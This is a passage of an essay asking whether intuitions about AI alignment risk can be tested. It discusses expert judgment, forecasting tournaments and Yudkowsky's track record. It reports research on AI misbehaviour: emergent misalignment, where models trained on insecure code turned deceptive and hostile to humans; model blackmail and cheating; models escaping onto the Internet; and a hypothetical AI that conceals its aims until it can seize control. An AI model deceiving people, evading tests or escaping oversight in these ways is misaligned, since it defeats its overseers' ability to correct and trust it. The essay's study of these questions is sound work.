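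The system therefore makes judgments it can't explain, as Polanyi's experts do. Yet anyone can test such a judge without understanding how it works, by counting its right answers or checking what sways it. The researchers added the names of famous laboratories to descriptions of the losing ideas to see whether prestige would sway the system, and its accuracy held up.

Before a laboratory runs its next hundred alignment experiments, it could ask theorists and practitioners to predict the results. For Kutasov and colleagues' work on blackmail, a good question would have been whether a model would behave better after training on scenarios like the test or on advice to users with ethical dilemmas. Nobody would have to defend their predictions, and anyone who was right much more often than the others would deserve more trust about the next experiment, even if they couldn't explain their judgment.

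Yudkowsky could fairly decline to take part, because his intuition is mainly about AI far more capable than any a laboratory can safely test. But then the obstacle to checking his intuition would be the lack of results, even if he could put everything he knows into words.

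## When can expert intuition be trusted, and does alignment qualify?

People need results both to develop good intuition and to check it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both reached this conclusion, though Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong and Klein had studied people whose intuition is impressively good. They expected to disagree when they began working together, but they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on most of the questions that matter.

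### Two conditions

Klein's best-known subjects were fireground commanders, who direct crews at a fire and have no time to compare plans. In a 1986 study, he and his colleagues expected the commanders to choose between two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one. They came up with it using patterns they had learned from more than ten years of real and imagined fires. They then pictured how the plan would go, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and looked for another only if they couldn't fix it.

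Kahneman had begun with the opposite experience. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training by watching them in field tests and interviewing them. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well the man would do in combat. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still had that feeling. He called this the "illusion of validity".

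To explain the difference, Kahneman and Klein borrowed the psychologist Herbert Simon's idea that intuition is just recognition. A cue in the situation brings back stored information, which supplies the answer. This works only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has learned them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A building about to collapse probably gives early signs, but a share about to rise probably doesn't, because traders who noticed the signs would already have bought it. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where good players lose many hands.

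Skilled people often can't name the cues they use. Nurses in a newborn intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and pieced together a list of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the list with nurses at another hospital and used it to train new nurses. In Collins's terms, much of what the nurses knew was relational. The same method might suit an alignment researcher who can see that a proposal is flawed but can't state the principle, because the interviewer asks about particular cases instead.

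Kahneman and Klein also concluded that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. A skilled intuition and a bad guess can feel the same. How sure people feel depends largely on how well their information fits together, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make them very sure. Ngo had a similar worry about beautiful theories. Kahneman and Klein advise looking instead at how regular the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it.

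They accept that some people have rare talent. The chess champions Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find, but those grandmasters could see that the champion was right once he explained his reasoning. Coral's password hash passes this test, because a reader who would never have invented it can follow why it is better than seven keys. Yudkowsky's intuition about alignment did not pass it with Ngo, even after hours of conversation.

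### Where experts do well

Kahneman and Klein drew on *Competence in experts* (1992), a review in which the psychologist James Shanteau argued that researchers had reached different conclusions about experts because they had studied different fields. Researchers who thought poorly of experts had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those with a higher opinion had studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same.

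| How experienced people performed | Professions |
|---|---|
| Well | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Badly | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Well at some tasks and badly at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

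Experts tended to do well when they judged things rather than behaviour, faced similar problems repeatedly, and found out whether they had been right. Alignment researchers judge the behaviour of systems that change every few months, so their work seems closer to psychiatry than to soil judging. But they can run the same model a thousand times under the same conditions, which a psychiatrist cannot do with a patient.

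Kahneman and Klein think most professions belong in the last row of the table. They call this "fractionated expertise". An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. So it makes little sense to ask whether someone is an expert on alignment without saying which question they are answering.

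### What each group finds out

| Group | Question that gets an answer | How soon | Question that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security professionals | Does this attack work? | Often within minutes | Is a system safe if nobody has broken it? |
| People who train models | How did this change affect the model's behaviour in tests? | Hours to months | Will the method work on far more capable AI? |
| Theorists of superhuman AI | Does this proof hold, and do colleagues accept this argument? | Minutes to years | Does the theory describe a real superhuman AI? |

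Security professionals meet both conditions when they look for vulnerabilities, but they seldom find out whether a design that nobody has broken is safe. Their predictions that a design will fail therefore deserve more trust than their predictions that it will hold. Yudkowsky mostly predicts that alignment proposals will fail, but his predictions concern systems that nobody can yet attack.

People who train models get a great deal of feedback, and there is some evidence that their environment contains cues worth learning. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five AI models to predict how 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs would affect their scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right 82% of the time. Its R², a measure of how closely predictions follow results, was 0.49,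 where 1 would be a perfect fit. Under a simple statistical model, the idea that such a forecaster ranks highest will on average achieve

√0.49 = 70%

of the gain from the best idea available. Its skill was uneven, with an R² of 0.94 on a task about toxic comments and 0.39 on one about dog breeds. These were ordinary engineering tasks, so the result doesn't show that alignment experiments are equally predictable.

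Human experts may not get enough practice to learn such cues. The researchers Wen and colleagues tested had published nearly 19 papers each on average, but they couldn't tell which of two methods had worked. GPT-4.1 had presumably been trained on far more of the literature than any of them had read, and it also did no better than chance until it was trained on the outcomes of 6,000 past comparisons. Reading the literature doesn't seem to be enough, and a researcher who waits months for each result won't see 6,000 outcomes in a career.

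People did better in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, a 2026 study that used yes-or-no questions about advances in AI research. They got 73% right, while GPT-4o got 52.5% with the same evidence. The researchers recruited people after many of the events had happened and told them to skip any they recognized, but half-remembered news could still have helped. The questions were also about whether an advance would occur, and someone could have good intuition about that without knowing which of two methods works better.

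Theorists get excellent feedback on their mathematics. If they try to specify an AI that is indifferent to being switched off, they can check whether their equations have that property, and they can learn a lot about the equations from repeated failure. They can't learn from this whether a real superhuman AI will behave as the equations describe. When theorists reject an informal proposal, they usually find out only whether other people agree. If they assess their own judgments, practice may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

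### The insecure code experiment

Alignment researchers have had at least one good test of their intuition. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without telling them it was insecure. The model then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The team called this "emergent misalignment". It did not appear when they trained the model on secure code, and it largely disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

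The team wasn't looking for this. *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, an account by one of its members, describes a project on whether models can report their own habits. He happened to ask the model how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself much lower than the original model did. A colleague suggested checking whether this was true. The model refused to give them a recipe for napalm, but when they asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, one of its answers was clearly misaligned. The question they eventually published gets such an answer only about 5% of the time. At that rate, someone who asked it ten times would have seen nothing wrong with a probability of

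0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. It gave them a long list of possible experimental outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Evans's summary, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* adds that the survey was pre-registered, meaning the team had committed to its plan in advance. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans called it a "little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the finding.

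Evans gave an overall verdict rather than separate scores for theorists and practitioners, so the survey can't show which group has better intuition. It does help address hindsight bias, which is a concern because many people said the result was obvious once the paper was out.

Yudkowsky was not one of them. He wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome" and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He took it to suggest that the model had a single internal sense of good and bad, which might keep AIs useful for longer before they turned on people. He did not expect this to last in a superhuman AI, and said the final outcome would be the same. The admission is to his credit, and failing to predict one result about GPT-4o doesn't refute a claim about much stronger systems. But if surprising results from existing models are never evidence about that claim, he can't use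 them to train his intuition about it either.

Some pessimists felt that they had expected something like this, because they had always assumed that training would generalize in strange ways. They deserve a little credit, but almost any odd result would have fitted that assumption. Evans's team also trained models to answer with bird names that were common in the 19th century, and some began to act as if they were living then, citing the electric telegraph as a recent invention. The team discovered this by accident too. The pessimists' assumption fits both findings, but it would not have led anyone to look for either.

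In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since put similar questions to AI models in a much larger test. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether training a certain model on certain data would make a certain kind of misbehaviour more common. On a set where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. The researchers then had an AI rate how strongly and how broadly the training data encouraged misbehaviour. They used a formula to combine those ratings with how common the misbehaviour usually was and how often the model showed it before training. This method was right 69.7% of the time. As with the doctors who examined biopsies, the AI noticed useful features, but the formula was better at combining them. The study measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, so the results may not show how the models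 would act in open conversation.

### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Practice can make intuition worse if the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he was usually right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease himself. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback "wicked".

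People who train models sometimes get misleading feedback. Evans described a training set of recipes in which only the fish and seafood dishes contained poison. Most of the data was good, and the resulting model seemed fine. When asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A researcher who ran only ordinary tests would have wrongly concluded that adding enough good data fixes the problem. Evans also said that Anthropic had been using internal models trained to help with any request, without realizing that the models had become somewhat malicious.

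The measurements can mislead as well. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first suggested that a handful of good examples could undo emergent misalignment almost at once. The researchers later found that much of this effect came from the length of the training answers. After evening out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that results also depend on who or what judges the answers, and that two models with the same overall score can misbehave in different ways. Larrick and Feiler argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that feedback must be both accurate and immediate, but people who train models can count only on it being fast.

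### Verdicts on imagined cases

Theorists of superhuman AI do much of their work on imagined cases, such as Yudkowsky's time machine that prints instructions for making paperclips. Philosophers do too, and they have argued for years about whether their judgments about such cases can be trusted. Critics showed that irrelevant details can change ordinary people's judgments, and defenders replied that trained philosophers would be less easily swayed.

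The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested that reply in studies published in 2012 and 2015. They used cases such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, you can save the five only by pushing someone into its path. People tend to judge the diversion more harshly if they have just read about the pushing. Professional philosophers were no less prone to such order effects than other academics. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In the 2015 study, making them pause and consider other versions of the case did not reduce the effect, and those who claimed expertise on these problems were no less prone to it.

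A theorist can fairly object that a moral verdict has no agreed right answer, whereas "this AI would resist being switched off" is a prediction they can back with an argument. But the philosophers had arguments too, and years of thinking about imagined cases had not made their verdicts stable. Someone could cheaply run the same experiment on alignment researchers by giving them several imagined AI systems in different orders and asking how dangerous each one is.

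### Does a sense for abstractions carry over?

The theorists' best reply is that they trained their intuition in other fields. In mathematics, one bad step ruins a promising proof. In economics, people find a way around a rule that ignores their incentives, and in evolutionary theory, an explanation based on the good of the species fails once somebody works out which genes would spread. Someone who has watched many abstractions succeed and fail might develop a general sense for which ones will hold in a new field. Yudkowsky said he came to understand powerful search by working through human intelligence and evolution. Shanteau lists mathematicians and physicists among the experts who perform well.

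Some evidence suggests that training in reasoning carries over to everyday problems. In 1988 Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett reported that graduate students in psychology and medicine became much better at applying statistical ideas to such problems, while students in chemistry did not. This is probably because psychologists and doctors constantly have to apply statistics to messy cases. That favours a theorist who has practised on many real examples over one who has mostly studied the equations. But the students were applying teachable rules to problems with known answers.

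But expertise in a field doesn't guarantee good intuition about every task in it. In 1969 Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky asked experts in statistics and research methods, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various experiments. When the experts followed their intuition, they chose badly and failed to apply rules they knew. Kahneman and Klein likewise note that a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well but not whether its shares are underpriced. Being right about the company makes the analyst overconfident about the shares.

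If some theorists have a general sense for abstractions, it should show up in fields where results come quickly. They could judge which unfamiliar theories from ecology or economics will predict new data, and compare their answers with those of people who lack their training. Success would give outsiders their first good reason to think the skill exists, though it wouldn't prove the theorists right about superhuman AI.

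The ability to notice that a situation fits no familiar pattern may carry over to alignment better than other expert skills. Klein regards it as a mark of real expertise, as when a good doctor sees that a patient's symptoms match no ordinary diagnosis. A theorist who says that superhuman AI will be too different for today's experience to apply may be using this skill. That would justify doubting the optimists but not being sure of disaster, since someone who recognizes a new situation doesn't yet know how it will turn out.

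Practitioners who expect present methods to keep working are also relying on their experience with models they have tested to carry over to models they haven't. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports was unexpectedly damaged. The firefighters had years of experience and excellent feedback, but none of it came from a building like that.

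## Can a forecast be held to account if its failures come only with superhuman AI?

The firefighters in the damaged skyscraper could not practise on a building like it. Yudkowsky thinks that whoever builds the first superhuman AI will be in the same position, and that nobody will get a second attempt. If he is right, the years before then may produce little evidence for or against his forecast, which would not be his fault. People still have to decide how seriously to take the forecast, but they can at least check whether he and his opponents treat the available evidence fairly.

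### How a method could pass every test and then fail

*AGI Ruin* argues that developers can't train an AI by letting it try to kill people and then correcting it, so they have to train and test it while it is too weak to do serious harm. After that, they depend on its good behaviour carrying over to a stronger AI, which will have options that no weaker system had. Some problems may appear only then, and others may come back after an early patch seemed to fix them. If the developers have made a bad enough mistake, nobody will survive to learn from it.

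Suppose an AI would seize control of its developer's computers only if its chance of getting away with it were above 50%. In three successive versions, that chance is 1%, 5% and 20%. All three behave perfectly, as would an AI with no interest in control. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two kinds of AI until the chance passes 50%, and by then a bad result may come too late to stop the AI.

Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could provoke some of these problems early, in a laboratory. He thinks this would be enough only if they foresaw all the important problems, reproduced them in the right form and found solutions that still worked on a much stronger AI.

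Paul Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But Christiano says they can learn from experiments and failures before then, and complains that Yudkowsky often conflates having only one critical try with being unable to learn beforehand. *AGI Ruin* does say that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, so the two men seem to disagree mainly about how much of that information will still apply on the critical try.

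There is nothing strange about a claim of this kind. Ice on a lake behaves in much the same way. A common rule of thumb for clear ice is

safe load in kilograms ≈ 4 × (thickness in centimetres)²

Ice 10 centimetres thick should therefore hold about 400 kilograms. Fifty people could walk across it one at a time, and a car weighing 1,500 kilograms might still fall through. The fifty crossings rule out very thin ice but are little evidence that the ice will hold a car. Someone who knows why ice breaks can instead drill a hole and check whether the ice is at least 19 or 20 centimetres thick. A forecast of failure is hard to test by trial when the failure comes only past a threshold, but a forecaster who understands the cause can often find something else to measure.

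Yudkowsky has another answer to people who ask him for near-term predictions, which is that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. This is sometimes true. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say whether it will survive the next minute, but its chance of surviving an hour is only

(1/2)⁶⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁸

But physicists know this because they have measured the half-life of other such atoms, and they can use the same half-life to predict that about half of a million such atoms will be left after a minute. A theory that makes the end point nearly certain usually also predicts something about the path.

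### Good news has to count too

Some simple arithmetic shows how evidence from weak models should affect belief in the threshold view. Suppose you start by thinking it equally likely to be true or false. You expect a weak model to behave well in a given test either way, but slightly less often if the view is true, because whatever causes the later disaster may occasionally show up early. Say the probability of good behaviour is 90% if the view is true and 95% if it is false. After one good result, Bayes' rule gives the threshold view a probability of

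(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 49%

After one bad result instead, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

A pessimist can therefore reasonably make much more of one case of blackmail than of one uneventful test. But uneventful tests add up. After twenty independent good results, the probability is

0.90²⁰ / (0.90²⁰ + 0.95²⁰) ≈ 25%

On these numbers, about 13 good results cancel out one bad one. The possible changes also have to balance. Before the first test, you expect a good result with a probability of 92.5% and a bad one with a probability of 7.5%, and

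0.925 × 48.6% + 0.075 × 66.7% ≈ 50%

which is where you started. If you would become more worried after a bad result, you have to become less worried after a good one, even if only slightly. Whoever counts the bad news must count the good news.

A pessimist could object that the 90% and the 95% are invented, and he would be right. If he thinks weak models will behave the same whether or not the threshold view is true, he should use 95% for both, and then no test of a weak model will change his mind. That is consistent, but it means he can't cite blackmail or cheating by today's models as evidence for the threshold view. Or he might think that dangerous AIs hide their intentions and so behave *better* in tests, say 97% of the time. A bad result should then reassure him, and his belief in the threshold view should fall from 50% to about 38%. He can defend any of these positions if he chooses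 it before seeing the result.

The figure of 25% also depends on the twenty results being independent, which they rarely are. If one model passes twenty tests because it recognizes all of them as tests, the results are worth little more than one, and belief should stay near 49%. If the results come from four separately developed models, five from each, and tests of the same model always agree, they count as four:

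0.90⁴ / (0.90⁴ + 0.95⁴) ≈ 45%

Even four may be too high a count, because AI companies copy each other's methods and train on much of the same text. Bad results overlap too, so if ten laboratories find that models cheat when the training environment leaks the answers, their findings shouldn't be counted as ten separate reasons for worry.

Yudkowsky has sometimes kept this kind of account in public. In a 2021 conversation with Christiano, he called one piece of news "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". He then said that another, a report that a program had learned Atari games from very little play, would refute Christiano's view of current AI if true. But they were arguing about how AI progresses, and he has not kept a similar public tally on alignment.

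### What became of earlier forecasts

Yudkowsky concluded that his side of the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson had been a correct argument about the wrong subject. He explained this to Ngo by describing a company that worries about how its app will handle a million users, but fails long before that because it can't hire enough programmers. Its ideas about serving a million users may have been sound. In the same conversation, he called his mistake foreseeable and said he thought he had concentrated too much on an audience that took Hanson's arguments seriously. He added that if he was wrong about other things, he could plausibly be wrong in a similar way.

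Few forecasters are this candid. But whichever mistake Yudkowsky made, an audience that relied on him in 2008 would have watched for the wrong thing, so it seems fair to record this as a miss. The miss isn't comforting, because he told Ngo that AI abilities had advanced faster than he expected.

In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) judged Yudkowsky's forecasting record to be mixed at best. One error he pointed to was Yudkowsky's confidence that AI would progress in sudden jumps, in one place and without much computing power. He thought Yudkowsky's arguments deserved serious attention but that people should not give Yudkowsky's dramatic conclusions undue weight. Garfinkel acknowledged that his examples were "cherry-picked", so nobody can work out a success rate from them.

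Yudkowsky's clearest miss came in September 2021. Ngo had imagined a period in which AI makes people much richer before it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky did not expect one, and wrote, "I expect AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.) In November he added a note calling the statement incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if".

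By September 2026, the self-driving car company Waymo had opened its driverless taxis to the public in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, the taxis completed 1,528,823 rides that month (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Yudkowsky's original forecast was therefore wrong. His softened version, which says only that he wouldn't have been surprised, is nearly impossible to score because hardly any outcome can contradict it. But he softened the forecast long before the outcome was known, so he wasn't covering up a failure.

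The same wording makes it hard to give Yudkowsky credit when he was right. When Ngo asked what impressive technology might arrive before the end, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by online anime companions that could hold impressively humanlike conversations. Companion chatbots became popular within a few years, but we can't count this as a hit if we excuse his similarly softened remark about cars. He reasoned, sensibly, that companions wouldn't need regulators' approval. He also expected the need for approval to hold back self-driving cars, but regulators approved them.

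He did better when he gave a number. In 2021 he put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at more than 16%, and AI did so in July 2025. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, marks this as correct. That is generous if he thought the chance was close to 16%, since he would then have expected it not to happen. The better comparison is with other people. In a forecasting tournament the next year, superforecasters gave the same result 2.3% and experts gave it 8.6%. On the squared-error score, where lower is better, the three forecasts get

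- Yudkowsky (at 16%): (1 − 0.16)² ≈ 0.71
- experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84
- superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

One question can't establish that he is a good forecaster, but he was less wrong than people with much better credentials.

Yudkowsky has made few such forecasts. In a later exchange with Ngo, he could recall no particular predictions from 2008 to 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. He said he wasn't supposed to be able to predict this from his view of the future. He also said that GPT-3's success was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had made something like an advance prediction of it.

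Yudkowsky did make a few testable predictions in that exchange. He was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not write reasonable, correct science papers, and he answered "largely 'nope'" for GPT-5. He suspected that real science needs deep thought, and that an AI trained until it could do science would probably no longer be safely shallow. Whether he was right about GPT-5 depends on how much human help you allow. But by 2026, AI agents were devising alignment methods that beat those of experienced researchers. Either shallow systems can do some real research, which he thought unlikely, or AI has passed a point he expected to be dangerous and people have so far survived. Both possibilities count somewhat against his 2021 view. He could reply that these agents are still well below the danger threshold, but then he should say where he now thinks it is.

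Ngo also predicted in that exchange that AI could do mathematics "shallowly" because mathematics is like Go. AI has since become extremely good at mathematics, so half of the prediction came true. Nobody can judge whether AI does it shallowly, because the two men never agreed on how to tell.

### Optimists and sceptics have records too

Some technology optimists have been wrong for much the same reason that pessimists give for distrusting today's alignment results. In Crooked Timber's *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (2021), the writer recalled being won over by successful desert trials, which turned out to have solved only the easiest part of the problem. The writer also admitted to some wishful thinking, having never liked driving and getting older. Five years later, self-driving taxis were running in 14 cities, so the writer had been early rather than wrong about the technology.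 Yudkowsky's remark about cars would also have held up better in an audit in 2021 than it does now.

People who worked on self-driving cars seem to have judged the timing well. *self driving car bets* reports that almost everyone its writer talked to thought a 50% chance of the technology being ready by 2023 was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said that figure seemed crazy. This is a point in favour of hands-on experience, though there were only three of them and the question was about a machine they were already building.

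An optimist about alignment who says that present methods will keep working also makes a forecast that could fail only with superhuman AI. By the rule about good and bad news, he can count years without serious incidents in his favour only to the extent that they were less likely under the threshold view than under his own. He also has to count the years with such incidents, including the one in which OpenAI's models broke out onto the Internet.

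### A tournament about the end of the world

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to collect forecasts from both sides under the same rules. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons. The organizers paid people who persuaded others. They could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say.

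The Forecasting Research Institute defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and AI extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. These are the median forecasts, with only the AI experts in the expert rows:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
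| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median chances of human extinction by 2100, from all causes, of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Even the experts were far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger.

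The exact figures may not be reliable. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where people often discuss AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement noted that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may not have been typical. Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less prone to this, but even a much smaller effect could matter, because the experts' and superforecasters' figures for AI extinction by 2100 differ only by a factor of eight.

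Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to estimate lower risks. But predicting opinions is different from predicting events, and the superforecasters' advantage came from knowing what other superforecasters would say.

Four months of paid argument changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the result was unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the people most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

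That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits the threshold view. Someone who believes that AI will seem manageable until it suddenly becomes lethal should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The threshold view does not explain why the same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was about AI in the long run.

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

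| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups of forecasters expected much more progress than there was in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and making hydrogen with renewable electricity, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* attributes this partly to the number of questions about rare events and slow-moving trends. A pessimist about AI can fairly add that extending the current trend will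 fail at the kind of threshold he is worried about.

The tournament's organizers had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Accuracy on 38 questions is only a rough measure of skill, so a weak link could have gone unnoticed. Still, neither side can cite the tournament as proof that better forecasters agree with it.

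The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI's progress, but that doesn't show they are right about the risk. A person can foresee that AI will become good at mathematics without knowing whether it will kill anyone. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The experts' figures were 2% and 6%. These answers suggest that a superforecaster who now expects AGI by 2070 should raise their estimate about fourfold, which would still leave it well below that of an expert who expects the same.

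### What a pessimist could commit to now

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project in which the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics (most of them superforecasters) work together for eight weeks. It asked them to look for questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median worried participant began with a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended with 20%, while the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

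One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement was about things that nobody would observe by 2030.

Five percent is not much, but the method is the right one. To show what a useful question looks like, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried person who starts at 25% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%:

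0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

She has said in advance what would reassure her and how much more she should worry if it doesn't happen. The sceptics also committed themselves by saying that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory would. A sceptic who was unmoved when OpenAI's models attacked another company should explain why that wasn't the kind of demonstration he had in mind.

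Yudkowsky has named a few results that would surprise him. He told Ngo that he didn't think people could get an AI to make two strawberries identical down to the cellular level, and put them on a plate, without the world ending. This prediction is definite, but if he is right, nobody will survive to check it. He also said he would be "very pleasantly surprised" by five years in which AI could dramatically increase world GDP and people used it to do so. That result could come much earlier, but he added that no single principle of his ruled it out, and he didn't say how much less worried it would make him.

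Supporters of the threshold view could make it easier to test by saying what they think will cause the failure. If they expect an AI to behave well only until it can win, then a weaker model that *believes* it can win should already behave worse. Researchers could give models staged opportunities to escape and see whether they misbehave more when escape seems more likely to succeed. They would also have to look inside the network for signs that the model had recognized the test. If supporters instead think that good behaviour won't carry over to new kinds of situation, then it should get worse as situations become less like the training data, and more capable models should not be much better at avoiding this.

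They could then attach a number to the result. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% might say that he would lower it to 85% if three generations of models in a row showed no such rise in misbehaviour. His odds of catastrophe would fall from 19 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1, so he would be treating the result as

19 / 5.7 ≈ 3.3

times as likely if he is wrong as if he is right. He would still be very worried. An optimist could say, before the same experiment, how far he would raise his own estimate if the misbehaviour did increase.

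## How can an outsider choose between rival experts?

Even if both sides name their tests in advance, the results may take years. Governments, investors and voters have to decide whom to listen to before then. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral, a security professional, is pessimistic about their chances of choosing well. She says that people with security mindset can notice when others lack it, but people without it struggle to tell who has it.

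### The man in the suit

Coral takes this idea from the programmer and investor Paul Graham. People with good taste in design can recognize good designers, but most chief executives don't have good taste. If Samsung wanted its own Steve Jobs, Coral says, it would end up with a man in a suit who was good at pretending to be Jobs. She expects Amber's investor friends to make the same mistake by backing a project leader who looks sober and boasts that his system rejects over nine thousand common passwords. She thinks he will show them 36 of these on a slide, and they will be even more impressed when one of them sees his own password there.

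But if Coral is right that outsiders can't recognize the deeper skill, Amber can't tell whether Coral has it or just talks well about hashes. Such a skill is easy to fake, and a sincere person can easily be wrong about having it. The argument that explains why investors ignore Coral therefore also gives them a reason to be wary of her.

An outsider can look for a test whose result takes no expertise to judge. One reader of the dialogue suggested that Amber's company offer $10 million for each security hole anyone could demonstrate. Another objected that companies often refuse to pay for flaws that don't look serious to the person in charge. Still, even Mr. Topaz could see that something was wrong if a stranger got a drone to hand over the company's money.

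### Claims that anyone can check later

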